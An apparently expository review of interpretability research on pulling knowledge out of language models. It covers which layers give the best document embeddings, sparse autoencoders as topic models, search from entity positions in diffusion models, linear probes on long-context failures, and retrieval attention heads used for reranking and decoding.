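People more often want to get knowledge out of a model than to change it. They may want to find documents on a topic, read a fact from a model's hidden states, or get the model to use a fact in its prompt. Knowing where the information is could help with all three, but the useful location might be a layer for finding documents, a token for reading a fact, and a few attention heads for getting the model to use its prompt.

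### One vector for a whole document

Many search systems turn each document into a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. A simple way to get an embedding from a language model is to average the hidden states of one layer over all tokens.

Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common. Suppose every state in a 100-token passage about the Space Needle has a topic component of length 1, and a single state also has a component of length 10 for the city. Averaging leaves the topic component at length 1 but shrinks the city component to 0.1. If a passage about the Eiffel Tower has the same topic component and an equally long city component at right angles to Seattle's, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.99. A search for famous towers would find both passages, but a search for towers in Seattle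 would give them nearly the same score.

Averaging the states can also remove information about which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt found that models seem to add the same label to the states of an entity and its attribute. If each state were exactly the sum of a word's representation and its label, "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam" and "Ann loves jam, Bob loves pie" would have identical averages, because both contain the same words and use each label twice.

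### Which layer makes the best embedding?

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last. The improvement averaged between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

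They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialized for the training task, which for GPT-like models is predicting the next token. Their results for image models fit this explanation. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer in AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, but kept rising up to the last layer in four models trained in other ways.

The tasks involved classifying, clustering and reranking texts, not searching a whole collection. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer also favours the intermediate layers somewhat, since a few of them will score well by luck. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) included search tasks and found a different pattern. Scores rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and then recovered near the top, usually peaking in the last few layers but not always in the very last one.

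The best layer also depends on how researchers read the hidden states. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models on 13 datasets. Early layers were best in 61.1% of runs when they averaged over tokens, but late layers were best in 66.8% when they read only the special first token that models like BERT use as a summary. This makes sense because an average includes every word from the first layer onward, while a single position receives information about the other words only through attention, over successive layers.

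For BERT-like models, the best layer scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the last on average, but finding it requires labelled data. Batra and colleagues therefore designed a rule that chooses a layer from the geometry of the hidden states alone, and it gained 1.2 of the 3.0 points. They tested four small GPT-like models only on multiple-choice questions, where the best layer scored 1.6 points higher than the last. Choosing a layer can improve embeddings, but a middle layer is not reliably the right choice.

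### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

An embedding that preserves topics can also be split into them. Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* that SAEs already do this. They start with a version of LDA for embeddings. For each chosen topic, it draws a small vector that points roughly in that topic's direction, where standard LDA would draw a word. The document's embedding D is the sum of these vectors plus noise.

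They then assume that each document has a very large number of tiny contributions, that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction, and that the strengths of different topics vary independently. The embedding becomes:

D = Wa + noise, where a = sθ

The columns of W are the topic directions, θ is the topic mixture, and s is the total strength of the contributions. If s is 10 and the document is 70% geology and 30% politics, a is (7, 3). Given D, the most probable a is the one that minimizes

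‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σ_k a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0

The first term comes from assuming normally distributed noise with variance σ². The second comes from assuming that the probability of a total strength s falls exponentially at rate β. The topic shares add up to 1, so the entries of a add up to s. This is also the loss of a common type of SAE with decoder W and feature activations a, which penalizes the sum of the activations. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features.

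The least secure step in the derivation involves κ, a parameter that controls how closely the topic shares in a particular embedding follow the document's underlying mixture. The derivation treats the shares and the mixture as equal, which requires a large κ, but then sets κ to 1 to obtain the SAE loss. At κ = 1, the geology share in embeddings of documents that are 70% geology would have a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The features may therefore describe the topic shares in one embedding better than they describe the document's mixture.

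To compare SAEs with ordinary topic models, the researchers trained SAEs on embeddings of whole documents, learned which words go with each feature, and merged similar features into topics. They then showed a language model five of a topic's top 20 words and one word from another topic, and asked it to pick the word that didn't belong. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the language model was right 54.3% of the time for the SAE method and 44.6% for the best of eight other methods, averaged over five collections of text. With 500 topics, the figures were 40.5% and 31.8%. Some of this advantage may come from the merging step, which groups features whose words have similar embeddings.

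Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are themes that combine to explain an embedding, not directions for steering a model. The experiments support the claim about themes. The claim about steering is based on the derivation and on other researchers' failures to steer with SAEs. But the derivation describes how features fit embeddings and doesn't cover what happens when someone adds a feature's direction to a model's hidden states. A direction could both represent a theme and steer a model, and features from Temporal SAEs and Mean-Chunk did steer generated text. The topic models also started from finished document embeddings, so they needed no information about layers or tokens.

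### Searching from the entity's position

If averaging blurs facts, a search for a fact might work better from the position of the entity it is about. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) tested this in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, two masked diffusion models in which every token can attend to every other.

They first traced how LLaDA recalls facts from CounterFact. They hid the subject with the mask tokens that these models see in training, rather than adding noise, and then restored clean states at its position. Restoring layers 0 to 8 recovered 94% of the lost probability. Restoring only the attention in layer 0 recovered 24%, and restoring only the MLPs in layers 1 to 8 recovered 78%. Restoring both together again recovered 94%.

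Attention in layer 0 mostly brings information from the words that express the relation into the subject's tokens. When the subject's tokens could attend only to those words in that layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained, compared with 3% when each token could attend only to itself. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT-like model can't do this, because the relation comes after the subject. In a diffusion model, the state at "Space Needle" can depend, from the first layer onward, on whether the sentence is about the tower's location or its architect. Guo and colleagues call this combined state the factual access state.

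They also traced when the information reaches the masked position, where the model writes the answer. Up to about layer 24 of 32, restoring a hidden state at the subject recovered 70% to 90% of the effect, while restoring one at the masked position recovered almost nothing. Between about layers 25 and 28, recovery fell at the subject and rose at the masked position. In another test, restoring the subject's states in layers 0 to 8 recovered only 2% of the effect if the states in layers 18 to 25 stayed corrupted. So the fact has to remain available at the subject until late in the network, well after the early MLPs have retrieved it.

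The researchers ran the search experiment on 5,528 short texts, each giving one fact about one entity. Every entity had a text for each of four relations. A query could name one entity, or two, as in a request for the director of one film and the composer of another. They compared the state at each entity's name in the query with the states at the subjects of the texts. For two entities, they took the best match for each. The table shows how often the search found every text needed to answer the query. In "crossed" queries, the entities come before the relations ("the director of the former and the composer of the latter").

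| Search method | One entity | Two entities | Two entities, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 92.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Dream, one vector for the whole query | 83.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Dream, entity states after the first layer | 78.5% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Dream, entity states after the last layer | 81.0% | 38.3% | 21.8% |
| LLaDA, one vector for the whole query | 88.3% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
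| LLaDA, entity states after the first layer | 68.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| LLaDA, entity states after the last layer | 89.1% | 41.9% | 38.1% |

Reading the hidden states at the entities helped a great deal for queries that combined two facts and not at all for queries about one. But the comparison favours this method, because it uses the positions of the entities and returns one text for each, while a search with a single vector can return both of its texts for the same entity. A fairer baseline would split the query in two and search for each half with BM25.

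Two further tests show that the entity states carry information about the relation as well as the entities. When the search was limited to the eight texts about the two entities, no whole-query method found both correct texts more than 16.4% of the time, while the entity states did as well as before. When the researchers removed what layer 0 had added from the relation's words, the search still found the right entity every time but chose among its four texts at random. The method also worked on ordinary questions from HotpotQA that compare two things. States from the first layer found evidence in both relevant paragraphs for 41.8% of these questions, compared with 25.2% for BM25.

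In this case, knowing the right token improved the search results, but the findings about layers did not help. The search worked best from the last layer, by which point the model uses the answer position instead of the subject, so the entity and relation evidently remain readable at the subject after the model has stopped using them there.

The search needs only the entity and the relation. The answer comes from the text it finds, not from a fact stored in the model, so the search could work even for an entity the model has never learned anything about. Reading the answer itself from the hidden states is harder, and for most purposes it is easier to ask the model. The linear probes that Ravfogel and colleagues trained often failed even on facts that the models could recall.

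The tracing results improved knowledge editing. The model's state at a subject depends on the wording and direction of the question, so Guo and colleagues fitted each edit to many partly masked versions of the same statement, including reversed ones. This raised LLaDA's accuracy on reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2%, while an edit fitted only to the original direction left it at 22.5%.

### Finding the right place but giving the wrong answer

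When a search system puts documents into a prompt, the model still has to use them. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, tested this with two kinds of prompts. In the first, the model saw 100 pairs of random identifiers and had to give the partner of one identifier. In the second, it saw 30 documents, only one of which answered a question. They saved the state at the last token and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which pair or document was relevant.

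For the pairs, the probe at the best layer was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong answer. For the documents, it was also consistently more accurate than the model's answers. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma all showed this gap, which Lu and colleagues describe as "know but don't tell".

The model's task is harder than the probe's, though. The probe chooses one of 100 positions, while the model has to copy a long random identifier without a mistake. If the identifier takes 30 tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will copy the whole identifier correctly only 74% of the time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and answering from it are different abilities. Decoding the position also doesn't show that the model uses it.

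The layer at which probes locate information is more informative. Probes needed more layers to locate information in the middle of the prompt than at the start. In prompts with 30 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where probes did best at later layers. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) found a related delay in GPT-2, whose answer took more layers to settle when the relevant document was in the middle. Late retrieval may leave too few layers to use the information, but both results are correlations, and a harder position could cause both the delay and the errors.

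These findings explain some failures but don't correct them. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models have less trouble with the middle of a prompt. They still get worse as prompts grow, and attempts to fix this have concentrated on attention heads.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy information from long prompts. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to a token in the needle and the model then writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

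Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues call these retrieval heads. Disabling the top 50 brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while disabling 50 random heads lowered scores much less. Disabling retrieval heads also made Mistral-7B worse at answering questions about recent news articles. It hardly changed MMLU scores when the model answered without writing out its reasoning, presumably because those answers come from stored facts. Retrieval heads seem to matter much more for facts in the context than for stored ones.

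Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on how they are scored. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead scored heads by the amount of attention from the question's words to the relevant passages, so heads that find information without copying it can also score highly. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Disabling their set caused almost complete failure on the needle test, a much larger drop than disabling the original set.

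The set of heads doing the retrieval also changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that about 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 did so at some point. Disabling the heads that were active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number of heads with the best average scores. The test's design partly explains this difference, because it selects exactly the heads that are attending to the right word at that step. But the result does show that a fixed list of heads misses much of the retrieval.

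### Putting the heads to work

The simplest application uses the heads to search a long text. Zhang and colleagues added up the attention that 16 or 32 selected heads gave to each passage, kept the passages with the most attention, and ran the model again on those alone. On LongMemEval, which asks about long chat histories, Llama-3.2-3B scored 28.1 with the full history and 48.6 with the top ten passages. Most of that gain came from shortening the prompt, because the model already scored 44.9 with ten passages chosen by BM25. On CLIPPER, which tests claims about whole books, using the top five passages raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 63.9 to 74.1 but lowered the 3B model's slightly, from 25.2 to 24.4.

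The same heads can rerank documents that another search engine has found. Across 11 standard collections, reranking with the selected heads scored 1.2 to 3.0 points higher than a similar method that used all heads. This modest gain is the clearest measure of what locating the heads adds to document search.

Ye and colleagues used these heads while the model was writing. Their test prompt listed the links of a network, and the model had to follow a path one link at a time. As the prompt grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads, which are in layers 17 to 20 of 36, still ranked the right link among the top 5%, but the link received less attention, which diluted its signal.

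Their method, DySCO, therefore strengthens the signal. At each step, it runs the model up to the middle layers, identifies the tokens that the retrieval heads attend to most, and adds log β to those tokens' attention scores in every head. This multiplies their attention weights by β before all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. If β is 3, selected tokens that together had 10% of a head's attention end up with 25%.

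On 16,000-token prompts, Qwen3-8B found the whole path 33% of the time with DySCO, up from 19% without it. Replacing the retrieval heads with random ones gave 20%, so almost all of the gain depended on choosing the right heads. On 32,000-token prompts, DySCO raised the success rate only from 1% to 2%. On LongBench v2, a set of realistic questions about long documents, DySCO raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, but using random heads also raised it, to 47.0.

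Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads in training instead. They had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and trained it to prefer the normal answers. For the controls, they disabled the same number of non-retrieval heads. The table shows scores on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, with 128,000-token prompts.

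| Heads disabled to produce the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random heads, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

In Llama, targeting the retrieval heads roughly tripled the gain. The largest relative improvements were in citing sources and reranking passages, although the requests used in training averaged only 64 tokens. In Qwen3, targeting random heads worked slightly better than targeting retrieval heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to retrieval being concentrated in a few heads in Llama but spread across more in Qwen3. Knowing where retrieval happens therefore helps most when it is concentrated in a few heads.

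Designers can also change the number and width of attention heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of equal size and found that those with fewer, wider heads retrieved information from long prompts better. These models had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of their attention weights.
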